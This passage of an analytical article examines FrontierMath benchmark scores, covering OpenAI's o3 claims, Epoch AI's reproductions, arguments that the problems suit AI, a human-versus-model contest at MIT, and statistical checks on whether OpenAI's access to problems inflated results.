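In OpenAI's own tests, o3-mini's score depended heavily on the conditions. Without tools, the model solved 10% or less of the problems in one attempt and 20% when given eight attempts at each. With Python, it solved over 32% in one attempt. A majority vote among the eight answers could not have beaten 20%, because none of them was correct on the other 80% of the problems.

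Epoch AI also let o3-mini run Python, but the model scored only 11%, so something other than Python in OpenAI's set-up must have contributed to the difference. OpenAI may have allowed calculations longer than Epoch AI's 30 seconds, given better instructions or let the model reason for much longer.

Results on a programming test give a rough idea of how much a scaffold can raise a model's score. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix faults in real software, OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored 39% with an open-source scaffold and 61% with an internal one designed to get the most out of the model, a factor of nearly 1.6. If a better scaffold raised FrontierMath scores by the same factor, Epoch AI's 10% for o3 would become about 16%, which covers two-fifths of the gap to 25%. But there is no strong reason to expect the same factor on a different test, and the internal scaffold may have used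 more compute.

### Compute

Test-time compute could explain more of the 15-point gap than any other factor. OpenAI's December chart showed two scores for one model, about 17 points apart, which is slightly more than the gap. The lower score, shown by the dark bar, is close to what Epoch AI measured four months later. If the dark bar shows an ordinary run, Epoch AI roughly reproduced it, and the gap is what OpenAI gained by using more compute on each problem.

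Epoch AI allowed o3 and o3-mini about 100,000 tokens per problem in its tests. The larger ARC-AGI configuration used roughly 570 times as many. Epoch AI later raised its budget tenfold, which added only 4 points to GPT-5's score, but allowing a longer single attempt is a much smaller change than making hundreds of attempts and taking a vote.

Some of the extra compute went into longer reasoning. Glazer had the written reasoning from o3-mini's high-scoring run and described it to Matolcsi as extremely long. He said the model carried on a kind of dialogue with itself, did "a pretty good job" of catching its own errors, and backtracked until it found a solution it was confident in. This was close to what Tao had found missing in earlier models. Glazer's account also means the score did not come only from repeating short attempts and counting the answers. Matolcsi had doubted that longer reasoning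 would help much, and he added the account to his essay as a correction.

Glazer did not know how OpenAI had carried out the run. He wrote that the higher scores could reflect "some combination of extreme compute, tool use, scaffolding, majority vote, etc." Even with access to the reasoning, he couldn't separate the effect of compute from that of the scaffold. The two are hard to separate because a scaffold determines how a model uses its compute.

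### A different model

The December model never went on sale. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products. The released model could handle images, which the December model could not, but it did not offer the same level of test-time compute. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, OpenAI also said that the released model was smaller. Candid.Technology quotes Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying that the company had optimised it for cost, speed and everyday usefulness.

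The preview's lower score was about 8% and the released model scored about 10%. This suggests that the released model's smaller size and different tuning made little difference under ordinary conditions, though such changes could well make a model worse at mathematics. The comparison is loose because the problems and scaffolds differed and the preview's 8% may not have come from a single run.

o3-mini is a useful check. OpenAI published its 32% on the day it released the model, and Epoch AI got 11% from the version that anyone could use. One FrontierMath contributor, commenting on Matolcsi's essay, thought that OpenAI had probably reported its best internal version. If instead the two tests used the same model, a gap of 21 points arose without any change of version, and o3's smaller gap doesn't need one either.

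The change of version mattered more for what customers could buy. Even a customer willing to pay for 57 million tokens per problem could not have repeated the December test, because OpenAI no longer offered the model or the setting. The 25.2% came from a private experiment and was weak evidence of how well the released o3 would work for mathematicians.

A public model matched o3's 25% about eight months after the o3 announcement. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 25% on Epoch AI's scaffold with the smaller token budget. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 50% on the same 290 problems, in a test that Epoch AI ran itself.

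## The argument that the problems were easier for AI than they looked

OpenAI had reported that o3-mini solved about a third of FrontierMath, yet David Matolcsi could not get the model to write proofs that good 15-year-olds write for a school competition. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, from March 2025, he argued that both results could be right. FrontierMath's creators had tried to write problems that needed original thinking, but many of the problems probably needed only familiar techniques and a long, careful calculation. If so, how hard the Fields medallists found the problems was a poor guide to how well a language model would do on them.

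### Matolcsi's argument

The argument starts from the fact that FrontierMath problems require answers that a script can check, not proofs. Professional mathematicians had already objected to this. In his interview with Epoch AI, Richard Borcherds distinguished producing a numerical answer from coming up with an original proof. Kevin Buzzard made the same distinction in his December blog post, noting that research mathematicians mostly prove theorems and seldom look for numbers.

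Matolcsi also compared FrontierMath with the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school contest in which students have three hours to solve 15 problems with whole-number answers. He found that the main idea is almost always obvious to anyone who has seen enough similar problems, and that the difficulty lies in calculating correctly in the time allowed. He had helped choose problems for other contests with numerical answers, and had found it surprisingly hard to make them creative. Other organisers told him the same. He saw no reason in principle why a problem with a numerical answer couldn't require originality, but he suspected that many of FrontierMath's problems had turned out like the AIME's.

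Matolcsi's main evidence was the contrast with o3-mini's performance on proofs. He had tested it on KöMaL, a Hungarian competition that gives pupils a month to work on each set of problems. The model solved about 40% of the five-point problems and very few of the hardest, which are worth six. As a ninth-grader, Matolcsi had solved nearly all the five-point problems, spending about an hour on each.

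One of the problems that o3-mini failed to solve is whether a grasshopper can jump around the positive integers so that it lands on each one exactly once and the lengths of its jumps also include each positive integer exactly once. It can. After any number of jumps, the grasshopper can reach the smallest integer it has missed by jumping to a much larger number and from there to the missing one. It can then use the smallest length it has missed by jumping far away again and making a jump of that length. If it always goes far enough out, it never repeats a landing place or a length, and by continuing this way forever it covers every integer and every length.

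Four ninth-graders and an eighth-grader solved this problem in December 2024, but o3-mini got even the yes-or-no answer wrong every time Matolcsi tried it. Olli Järviniemi, a mathematician who contributed to FrontierMath, called the problem easy and very standard, and had written training material on the method. FrontierMath could not use the problem in this form, because guessing gives the right answer half the time and a script can't mark the proof, which is where all the difficulty is.

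Matolcsi's other evidence was that in OpenAI's test, o3-mini did almost as well on Tier 3 as on the whole set. If Tier 3 really were research mathematics and Tier 1 olympiad mathematics, similar scores on both would mean that the model matched researchers at the first and clever schoolchildren at the second. He guessed that it matched neither, and that a similar share of problems in each tier had turned out to be "unexpectedly idea-less and simple for the AI".

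This is the weakest part of Matolcsi's case because the even scores appeared in OpenAI's run but not in Epoch AI's, as he acknowledged in a footnote.

The evidence from proofs is stronger. However, Elliot Glazer described o3-mini reasoning at length and often catching its own errors, which might have helped with proofs too. Other tests from the same month had similar results to Matolcsi's. Several leading reasoning models averaged less than 5% when expert graders marked their proofs on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO).

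Matolcsi concluded that an outsider could learn very little from a FrontierMath score. He considered a new model that scores 60%. Suppose it solves every problem that needs only known techniques. If such problems make up 60% of the set, it can reach that score without an original idea. If they make up only 30%, it must also have solved about 43% of the remaining problems (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.43 ≈ 0.6). The public can't read the problems to tell which case applies. Matolcsi thought the model might have advanced from eighth grade to ninth in the first case, and might be close to a researcher in the second.

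He did think people could use the scores to rank models. He suggested he would learn more from problems that need little background, so that clever amateurs can judge them, and from proofs instead of numerical answers.

Evan Chen gave the best reply to the point about numerical answers. He argued that a FrontierMath solver has to write an algorithm where an olympiad contestant would write a proof. The AIME is therefore a doubtful guide to FrontierMath, since its problems have to be solvable by hand in 12 minutes. Chen granted that an algorithm does not perfectly replace a proof, and that olympiad answers are typically easy to guess and hard to prove. But he found FrontierMath's organisers "pretty ruthless" about rejecting problems when they thought a solver could extrapolate the answer from a few cases.

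### Knowing the literature

Even a well-made problem can be much easier for a model than for a person. Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician who contributed to FrontierMath, explains one reason in the Epoch AI interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. A person often gets stuck, realises that some intermediate result would help, and then has to find or prove it. Even suspecting that such a result exists takes much reasoning. A model that has memorised the literature already has the result and can skip this work.

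The curve problem described earlier shows how much work knowing a theorem can save. A solver who knows the Weil conjectures needs little more than three small counts, while one who had never heard of them would have to rediscover a major theorem of twentieth-century geometry.

Litt concluded that benchmarks mostly measure knowledge when models take them, even if the same questions measure reasoning in people. He said that any human who did as well as the models on FrontierMath would probably be a very successful researcher, but the models weren't. Second Thoughts had suggested something similar in December 2024, that a quarter of the problems might be easier than intended for a solver that knew a huge number of facts and tricks and had a thousand chances to find one that worked.

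Litt also thought that the way people write benchmark problems makes this more likely. Contributors are busy, so they tend to write up something they already know how to do, which existing techniques can solve. Or they try to write something hard in a field that isn't their own and produce a problem that is hard for them but easy for a specialist. Some problems only require understanding a difficult paper and putting numbers into its formula.

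Järviniemi's account of his own problem partly supports this criticism and partly contradicts it. Of Epoch AI's five original public sample problems, his was the only one with the top difficulty label, and it was the one whose published statement Matolcsi found to be faulty. Järviniemi, who has published several papers in the problem's subfield, was replying to a suggestion that an expert in the right subfield could solve any such problem instantly. He said that preparing his problem had taken him 20 to 30 hours and that solving it fresh would probably have taken him about five. He doubted that anyone could do it in two. But he also called the central insight "pretty routine" and said that the hard part was care over the details and the programming, and that other problems in the set needed more insight than his.

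Epoch AI can roughly test whether insight matters, because each problem has separate ratings for background, creativity and execution. In the interview with Litt, Epoch AI's Greg Burnham said that Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems with higher ratings for background and execution, while the creativity rating made no difference. GPT-5 and other models showed the same pattern.

This supports Litt's view that the scores depend heavily on knowledge. It also limits his explanation, because a model that could draw on the whole literature would not do worse as the background became more advanced. The result for creativity is harder to interpret. The models may avoid needing the intended idea, so its difficulty doesn't matter, or they may find hard ideas about as easily as simple ones. The ratings may also be poor, since they depend on someone guessing how long an expert would take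 to have an idea.

### Calculating instead of having an idea

Models can also solve a problem with a long calculation instead of an insight. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, a 2025 study that xAI paid for, gives a simple example from the AIME. The task is to rotate the parabola y = x² − 4 by 60 degrees anticlockwise about the origin and find the point in the fourth quadrant where the original and rotated curves cross.

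Every leading model solves this by working out the equation of the turned parabola and substituting one equation into the other. That leaves a fourth-degree equation:

3x⁴ + 2√3x³ − 25x² − 6√3x + 40 = 0

A clever student notices that the parabola is symmetrical, so rotating it has the same effect as reflecting it in the line y = −√3x. The crossing point must lie on that line. Putting y = −√3x into the original equation gives x² + √3x − 4 = 0, which can be solved with the quadratic formula taught in school. Both methods give x = (√19 − √3)/2, or about 1.31.

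The symmetry makes the problem manageable for a student in an exam, but a model that rarely makes algebra mistakes doesn't need it. On a harder contest problem about random lines through a hexagon, the official solution builds up from triangles to rectangles to the hexagon, while Grok 4 set up coordinates and worked out a fourfold integral.

It is debatable whether this makes the achievement less mathematical. Litt had doubts about benchmarks, but he thought grinding was a valuable skill for a mathematician. Many great mathematicians of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries were great calculators, he noted, and the proof of the four-colour theorem consists largely of cases that a computer checked. A model that solves a FrontierMath problem by brute calculation has still solved it, but this doesn't show that it could solve a problem where no such calculation is available.

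### Experiments and unproved assumptions

Access to Python makes some problems far easier. Another AIME question asks how many triples of whole numbers from 1 to 729 have cubes that add up to a multiple of 2,187. Solving this by hand takes a long analysis of cases, and Grok 4 without tools got it right in 2 of 100 attempts. In about a second, a program can go through all 531,441 pairs for the first two numbers and look up how many third numbers complete each pair.

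FrontierMath's contributors knew that solvers would have Python and tried to choose problems that Python wouldn't make easy, though some tried harder than others. Järviniemi wrote that the problems varied greatly in how easily their answers could be guessed, and that they also varied in whether they required depth in one skill or breadth across many, so he found it hard to say what a score of 30%, 60% or 85% meant.

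Järviniemi and Litt disagreed about a problem Järviniemi had written, which asks for the first six digits of a certain proportion among the prime numbers. Litt had GPT-4o run a simulation, which he said took no thought on his part beyond explaining what to compute. It produced the first three digits before Python ran out of time, and he wondered how many other problems could be solved by simulation. Järviniemi replied that getting only three of the six digits showed that his problem could not be solved this way, because he had considered naive simulation and asked for enough digits to prevent it from working.

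A rough calculation supports Järviniemi. If the primes behave roughly like a random sample, a proportion estimated from n of them has a standard error of at most 1/(2√n). An error of 0.0005, about right for three digits, takes a million primes. Six digits require an error a thousand times smaller, so they take a million times as many primes, or about a trillion, which is more than an ordinary Python script can process in a few minutes.

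Requiring answers with more digits does less to stop a solver that finds the right formula but can't justify it. A mathematician who suspects that a pattern always holds, or that a construction is the best possible, has to prove it before publishing, but a model answering a FrontierMath problem can assume it and calculate the answer. This seems to be at least part of what Glazer meant when he said that most Tier 3 solutions relied on heuristic shortcuts. Epoch AI later saw shortcuts on Tier 4 problems too.

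A problem from the 2024 IMO shows how a right answer can come from a wrong argument. A snail has to cross a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns from top to bottom. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column has more than one. Whenever the snail meets a monster, it goes back to the top, but it remembers where the monster was. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing. The answer is 3, which is surprising because trying the columns one by one could take 2,023.

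Epoch AI gave this problem to Grok 4 ten times. In several runs, the model gave the correct answer, 3, but its strategy was flawed. It used two attempts to find the monsters in two neighbouring columns, then zigzagged between them on the third, which is impossible if the monsters are diagonally next to each other. An olympiad marker would give this little or no credit, but a script that only compared answers would give it full marks. FrontierMath's rule against guessable answers should exclude a problem whose answer is 3, but a model can also reach a long answer through similarly flawed reasoning.

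Training probably widened the gap between the models' ability to find answers and their ability to write proofs. Sheryl Hsu, a researcher at OpenAI, told Scientific American that earlier reasoning models were very good at tasks that are easy to verify, such as mathematics problems with one correct number. Reinforcement learning needs a reliable signal of success, and checking a number against the correct answer provides one easily. FrontierMath's format is therefore close to the one the models had trained on most, while nobody had an equally easy way to mark proofs written in ordinary language.

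### Forty people at MIT

If the problems were much easier for AI than for people, a direct contest should show it, and Epoch AI held one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 30 March 2025. In its call for participants, *FrontierMath competition*, Epoch AI promised everyone $150 and advertised a prize pool of $10,000. To qualify, people had to show exceptional mathematical ability, for instance with a doctorate or a very strong competition record. Most of the eight teams had roughly equal numbers of undergraduates and subject experts. The teams could write code and use the internet, but not consult generative AI.

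The organisers wanted to compare reasoning, so they tried to reduce the models' advantage in knowledge. They chose seven general problems that a smart undergraduate could understand and 16 advanced problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, suited to the attending experts. Teams earned one point for each general problem and two for each advanced one, plus an extra point for each of the five subject areas in which they solved at least one problem. A team trying to win might therefore spend an hour on an advanced problem instead of easier ones, and solve fewer problems as a result.

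The teams solved between 13% and 26% of the 23 problems, or three to six each, and averaged 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium setting, solved five, or 22%. The standard error on five out of 23 is almost nine percentage points, so the model did about as well as the average team. Epoch AI also counted eight problems, or 35%, that at least one team had solved.

No team had an expert in all four advanced subjects, so the human average understates what a fully qualified team could do. The combined figure overstates human performance because it counts up to eight attempts at each problem, while the model got only one. Epoch AI estimated human performance on these 23 problems at about 20–30%, between the two figures.

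The competition also had far more Tier 3 problems than the full benchmark. To correct for this, Epoch AI calculated the success rate in each tier and weighted it by that tier's share of the 300 problems. Its published percentages fit only one division of the solved problems among the tiers:

| Tier | Problems in the competition | Weight in the full benchmark | Solved by at least one team | Solved by o4-mini |
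|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 40% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 16 | 40% | 2 | 2 |
| All | 23 | 100% | 8 (35%) | 5 (22%) |

For the teams together, the adjusted score is

0.2 × 4/4 + 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 2/16 = 0.517

or 52%. The same method raises the average team from 19% to about 30%. These are the two ends of the human baseline of 30–52%, which Epoch AI usually rounds to 30–50%.

Epoch AI distrusted the adjustment because of what it did to o4-mini:

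0.2 × 1/4 + 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 2/16 = 0.367

o4-mini's adjusted score predicts that it would get 37% on the full benchmark, but it had scored 19%. Epoch AI suspected that the competition's Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems were easier than most in those tiers. There were also very few of them. The three Tier 2 problems make up 40% of the adjusted score, so each is worth 13.3 points, compared with 2.5 for a Tier 3 problem. If o4-mini had missed one of the two Tier 2 problems it solved, its adjusted score would have fallen from 37% to 23%.

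If the easy problems inflated the human scores by the same factor as they did o4-mini's, the baseline of 30–52% would fall to about 15–27%. There is no particular reason to think the factor was the same, but the calculation gives an idea of how uncertain the range is. The four-and-a-half-hour limit probably also held people back more than it did the model, which took 5 to 20 minutes per problem. Participants who answered a survey had spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem.

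The raw results give this argument only limited support. Epoch AI found that o4-mini solved no problem that had defeated all eight teams. Given the table's breakdown by tier, the model and the teams must have solved the same two Tier 3 problems and the same two Tier 2 problems. Neither the model nor any team solved the other 14 Tier 3 problems. They differed only on three Tier 1 problems, at about undergraduate level, which at least one team solved and o4-mini missed. So there was no group of problems that looked hard to people but turned out to be easy for the model.

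This is what one would expect if much of the models' usual advantage comes from knowledge, since the organisers had deliberately reduced how much knowledge would help. But o4-mini still did about as well as teams of very able people on problems chosen to suit those teams, so its ability can't have been knowledge alone. The contest doesn't show whether it reasoned its way to all its answers or guessed some of them. In a preliminary test, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five problems as o4-mini.

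### Olympiad proofs in July 2025

Matolcsi's argument depended on models being bad at proofs, but they soon improved. In July 2025, about four months after his essay, OpenAI and Google each announced that an unreleased experimental system had reached gold-medal standard at that year's IMO, with 35 of 42 points. Both systems had to write full proofs. Glazer had predicted that o3 would easily win gold. He was wrong about o3, but other AI systems reached gold-medal standard within seven months of his prediction.

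Publicly available models were still far behind. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, had each model write 32 answers to each IMO problem and pick its best. Human judges then marked that answer without knowing which model had written it. Grok 4 earned 12% of the points, or 21% with a better prompt, and never more than three out of seven on any single answer. Epoch AI notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro received full marks in two of its four attempts at the third problem, so Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* was slightly too harsh in reporting that none of the five public models produced a completely correct solution.

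Yet Grok 4 was among the best models on FrontierMath. It scored 12% and 14% in two runs on Tiers 1 to 3, ahead of every other model Epoch AI had tested except o4-mini. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, describes a less extreme version of the same contrast. The public version of Deep Think set a record of 29% on the same tiers but reached only bronze standard on the IMO. Epoch AI attributed the record to an improved ability to solve short-answer problems that need deep background knowledge and precise calculation. Matolcsi had suspected that FrontierMath rewarded almost exactly these skills.

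So he was right about the models he could use, and a high FrontierMath score in the first half of 2025 did not mean that a model could write olympiad proofs. His doubt that better prompting and more computing would make much difference was less well supported. Lin Yang, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported matching the gold-medal score with the public Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only prompts and a scaffold. Epoch AI had not checked his work in depth but found it entirely plausible, partly because experts rated five of that year's six problems as unusually easy. If Yang's result holds, Gemini 2.5 Pro already had much of the ability to write olympiad proofs, even though it had done badly when MathArena tested it.

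## OpenAI's funding of the problems and access to them

Matolcsi's doubts about FrontierMath applied to every developer's models, but a further doubt applied only to OpenAI, because it had paid for the problems and had a copy of most of the answers. If its researchers used that copy while building o3 or later models, the scores could overstate how well those models handle unfamiliar mathematics.

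### How the arrangement became public

The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot of the benchmark. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders for the full project and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems and contributed money and technical expertise. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists this work under 2024/25 without giving a price. Contributors earned roughly $300 to $1,000 per problem, according to the LessWrong post *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*. At those rates, payments to contributors for 300 problems would total $90,000 to $300,000, not counting project staff.

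The contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before naming it in public. Epoch AI asked before the release in November 2024 but received permission only as the o3 announcement approached, so the first four versions of the FrontierMath paper don't mention OpenAI. On 20 December, about seven hours before the o3 livestream, Epoch AI posted a fifth version that thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes the full one-sentence acknowledgement, which doesn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems or had the solutions.

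In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch AI complained on LessWrong that many of the problem writers had not known about OpenAI's role, and that Epoch AI had not told them even after 20 December. The contractor had also heard second-hand that OpenAI had the problems and answers and used them for validation, which means measuring a model's performance during development. Meyer (2025) reported the story in Fortune on 21 January, in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

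Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologized in a reply on LessWrong and confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. He said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's funding or access until around the o3 launch, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI had told some mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, but not systematically, and it had never named the lab.

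Besiroglu also mentioned two safeguards. OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train models on the material, and there was a held-out set, a group of problems kept back so that nobody could prepare for them, which OpenAI had not seen. But at about the same time, Elliot Glazer wrote on Reddit that Epoch AI was still developing this set. OpenAI had therefore announced o3's 25% before anyone could check it against problems the company hadn't seen. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model* reprints both men's statements.

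### Who owns the problems and who can see them

Epoch AI published a fuller account of the terms a few days later. OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned. Epoch AI may test any company's models on them and publish the results without asking, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but Epoch AI admitted that many of them hadn't known.

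In the same account, Epoch AI said that OpenAI would also own the 50 held-out problems and would receive their statements, though not their solutions. Glazer had earlier promised to test o3 on problems to which OpenAI had "zero prior exposure", and had called the plan airtight.

Tier 4, which OpenAI also paid for, has stronger protection. When GPT-5.4 came out in 2026, Epoch AI gave this breakdown of the private problems:

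| Problems | OpenAI has | Epoch AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 (290) | All 290 statements and 237 solutions | 53 solutions |
| Tier 4 (48) | 28 statements with their solutions | 20 statements with their solutions |

For held-out problems in Tiers 1 to 3, OpenAI therefore lacks only Epoch AI's solutions, while for those in Tier 4 it has neither the questions nor the answers.

### The case against the arrangement

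Epoch AI had contributors sign confidentiality agreements and asked them not to discuss the problems by email or write them up in shared online editors, in case the text leaked. A mathematician who followed these rules would naturally conclude that no AI company would see the work, and according to The Decoder's account of the LessWrong complaint, most contributors believed that. Some would probably have refused to take part, or asked for more money, if they had known that the customer was OpenAI and not a research nonprofit. Others cared about the risks of AI and had hoped to help measure dangerous progress, and they now learned that their work might speed it up.

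Rival companies had a different grievance. OpenAI could run its own models on the problems as often as it liked and choose which results to publish. Google, Anthropic and xAI could not, because OpenAI controlled who saw the questions. Epoch AI would test their models, but a company learns much less from one score for a finished model than from testing dozens of versions during development.

The verbal promise also did not rule out those tests during development. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* raises the possibility that OpenAI could use FrontierMath to check a process reward model, a second AI model that grades each step of the first one's reasoning. Few collections of hard problems come with worked solutions by experts, so FrontierMath would be valuable for testing whether the grader can tell good steps from bad ones. The main model would then improve without training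 on any FrontierMath problem, so OpenAI would not have broken its promise.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" in comments that Meyer reports. He wanted OpenAI to say whether it had trained on the material directly or indirectly, and whether it had used data augmentation, which means making new examples by altering existing ones, for instance by changing the numbers in a problem. A model trained on many variants of a problem could learn the method without seeing the original.

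The economist Paul Romer argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that withholding the solutions to the 50 held-out problems would not keep OpenAI from preparing for them. If Epoch AI could find mathematicians to solve the problems, he said, OpenAI could spend some money and time hiring others to do the same, or pay the people who wrote them. He compared the arrangement to an exam where one rich student gets all the questions in advance.

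Romer also rejected Glazer's view that OpenAI had no incentive to lie. He wrote that a scientist caught lying loses everything, so lying is rarely worthwhile in science. A technology company in a winner-take-all market, however, may need a lie to last only until its competitors are gone, because customers then have no alternative. His argument is a reason not to rely on OpenAI's reputation as a safeguard, but it is not evidence that OpenAI lied. Google and Anthropic are also still competing with OpenAI, so the outcome the argument depends on has not happened yet.

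### What Epoch AI and OpenAI replied

Epoch AI accepted almost all of the complaint about disclosure. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started, and to publish such agreements. It defended the commission, arguing that a benchmark of this size is expensive, that customers usually own the work they commission, and that an industry sponsor makes a benchmark more influential.

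Besiroglu argued that AI labs benefit from a test their models haven't trained on, because a company that trains its models on its best test loses a way to find out whether its research is working. Glazer believed that OpenAI's score was genuine but said that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before completing its own evaluation.

Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, made the most direct denial. He wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data at all to guide the development of o1 or o3. This goes further than the promise Besiroglu described, because it rules out validation as well as training. But it covers only those two models, and outsiders could not check it. OpenAI had not answered Fortune's question about the training of o3 when Meyer's article appeared.

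Several people urged Epoch AI to get OpenAI's promise in writing. One of the contributing mathematicians replied that this would not reassure him much, because nobody could verify that OpenAI had kept it and because people often train on test data without noticing. A problem can enter a training set when an employee pastes it into a document or when a model's earlier answers go back into the data. A contract can't prevent such accidents, though test results can sometimes reveal them.

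Romer predicted that OpenAI would never let Glazer carry out an independent assessment of o3. Epoch AI did test the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, but because this was not the December version, the test could not settle whether access to the problems had helped produce the 25% score. The review *Thinking Machines* (2025) still calls the o3 result "somewhat controversial". It mentions Epoch AI's 50-problem holdout set, but not that the set was unfinished when OpenAI announced the score.

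### How access could raise a score

OpenAI could have gained from its access in several ways, and they would leave different traces.

Training on the solutions OpenAI has would be the easiest case to detect, because the model would do better on those problems than on equally hard ones whose solutions OpenAI lacks. If OpenAI instead paid people to solve the problems whose statements it had, and trained on their solutions, the model would improve on all of Tiers 1 to 3, including the 53 held-out problems, so a comparison within those tiers would not reveal it. The 20 held-out problems in Tier 4 would still be a fair test.

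Validation can raise a score through luck or through real improvement. Suppose OpenAI had ten versions of a model, each able to solve 30% of problems like those in FrontierMath, and tested them on 180 of the problems. The standard error of each score is √(0.3 × 0.7/180), or 3.4 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the ten scores would on average be about 35%, or about 1.5 standard errors too high. Real versions of a model tend to succeed and fail on the same problems, which would make the gain smaller. The gain from luck would disappear on new problems, so a held-out set can detect it.

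But if one of the ten versions is better at mathematics, validation helps OpenAI find it. That version will also do better on problems it has never seen, so a held-out comparison can't detect this help. The help doesn't make the score false, since the model can do what the score implies. It still gives OpenAI an advantage over companies that had to choose between versions without such a good test, and on that point the critics' complaint about fairness is valid regardless of the comparison results.

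### Comparing held-out problems with the rest

Epoch AI has reported the results of three OpenAI models separately for the two groups. For GPT-5 Pro, it counted every problem solved in either of the two runs described earlier. The results for GPT-5.2 Pro come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and those for GPT-5.4 Pro come from the announcement that gave the breakdown of access.

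| Model | Problems | OpenAI has the solution | Held-out | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1 to 3 | About 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) | About 0.2 |

All the scores predate the June 2026 correction. Epoch AI published only percentages for GPT-5.4 Pro, so the counts here are the whole numbers that fit them. In January 2026, Epoch AI fixed a fault in its grader and credited GPT-5 Pro with one more problem, but didn't say which group that problem belonged to.

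The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two small groups. For example, 20 of the 48 problems were held out, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48, including 10 held-out ones. If being held out made no difference to a problem's chance of being solved, the 15 solved problems would be like a random draw from the 48 and would include 6.25 held-out problems on average (15 × 20/48).

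The chance of drawing exactly k marked balls is

P(k) = C(20, k) × C(28, 15 − k) / C(48, 15)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For k = 10, the formula gives 184,756 × 98,280 / 1,093,260,079,344, or 0.0166. Adding the chances of 11 through 15 brings the total to 0.0202. The usual two-sided test also counts results on the other side that are no more likely than the one observed, which here are 0, 1 and 2 marked balls. These add 0.0073, giving a p-value of about 0.027.

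If the two groups were alike, a split at least this lopsided would occur about once in 37 times. But training on leaked solutions should have reduced the number of successes on held-out problems below 6.25, and there were 10. Epoch AI concluded that there was no evidence of overfitting, which is when a model adapts to particular test problems and does worse on others like them.

The three Tier 4 results agree, but they are not independent, because they use the same 48 problems and a new OpenAI model usually solves most of what earlier models could. For instance, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 problems that any model had solved before Epoch AI tested it. If the held-out group happens to contain more problems that suit these models, all three comparisons will be skewed in the same direction.

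### What the small samples leave open

The Tier 4 comparison could detect only a very large leak. If the two groups were equally hard and a model solved 6 of the 20 held-out problems (30%), it would have to solve 17 of the 28 that OpenAI holds (61%) for Fisher's test to give a p-value below the customary 0.05. Solving 16 would not be enough, so access could almost double a model's success rate on those problems without producing a statistically significant result.

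The groups may also not be equally hard. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 held-out problems but only 5 of the 28 accessible ones, which could be luck but could also mean that the held-out problems are easier. If they are, comparing the groups could miss a leak. For example, if the model had solved two of the five accessible problems only because it had seen their solutions, its score without the leak would have been 3 of 28, but the published 5 of 28 would still be well below its held-out score.

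A leak can't explain most of the Tier 4 score, however. Without its five successes on problems OpenAI had access to, the model would have solved 10 of 48, or 21%. That is still slightly above the previous record of 19%, held by a Google model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. This calculation is far too harsh, because it keeps all 28 accessible problems in the total but gives no credit for them. On the 20 problems that OpenAI had never received, the model scored 50%.

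In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the held-out problems, as would be expected if there had been a leak. Epoch AI notes that the difference is not statistically significant, but with only 53 held-out problems the uncertainty is wide. A 95% range for the difference runs from about 4 points in favour of the held-out problems to about 25 points in favour of the others, so the data are consistent with either no advantage or a large one.

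One innocent explanation is the way Epoch AI chose the held-out problems. Glazer said on Reddit that Epoch AI was picking them at random from a larger batch it planned to add to the benchmark. If he meant the 120 problems added in February 2025, that batch was harder than the original set, with about 15 problems in Tier 1, 30 in Tier 2 and 75 in Tier 3 by the estimate given earlier. A random sample would be about 62.5% Tier 3, compared with about 35% for the rest of the benchmark.

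To see how much this could matter, imagine a model with no leak that solves 70% of Tier 1, 55% of Tier 2 and 35% of Tier 3. Its score on the held-out problems would be

0.125 × 70 + 0.25 × 55 + 0.625 × 35 = 44%

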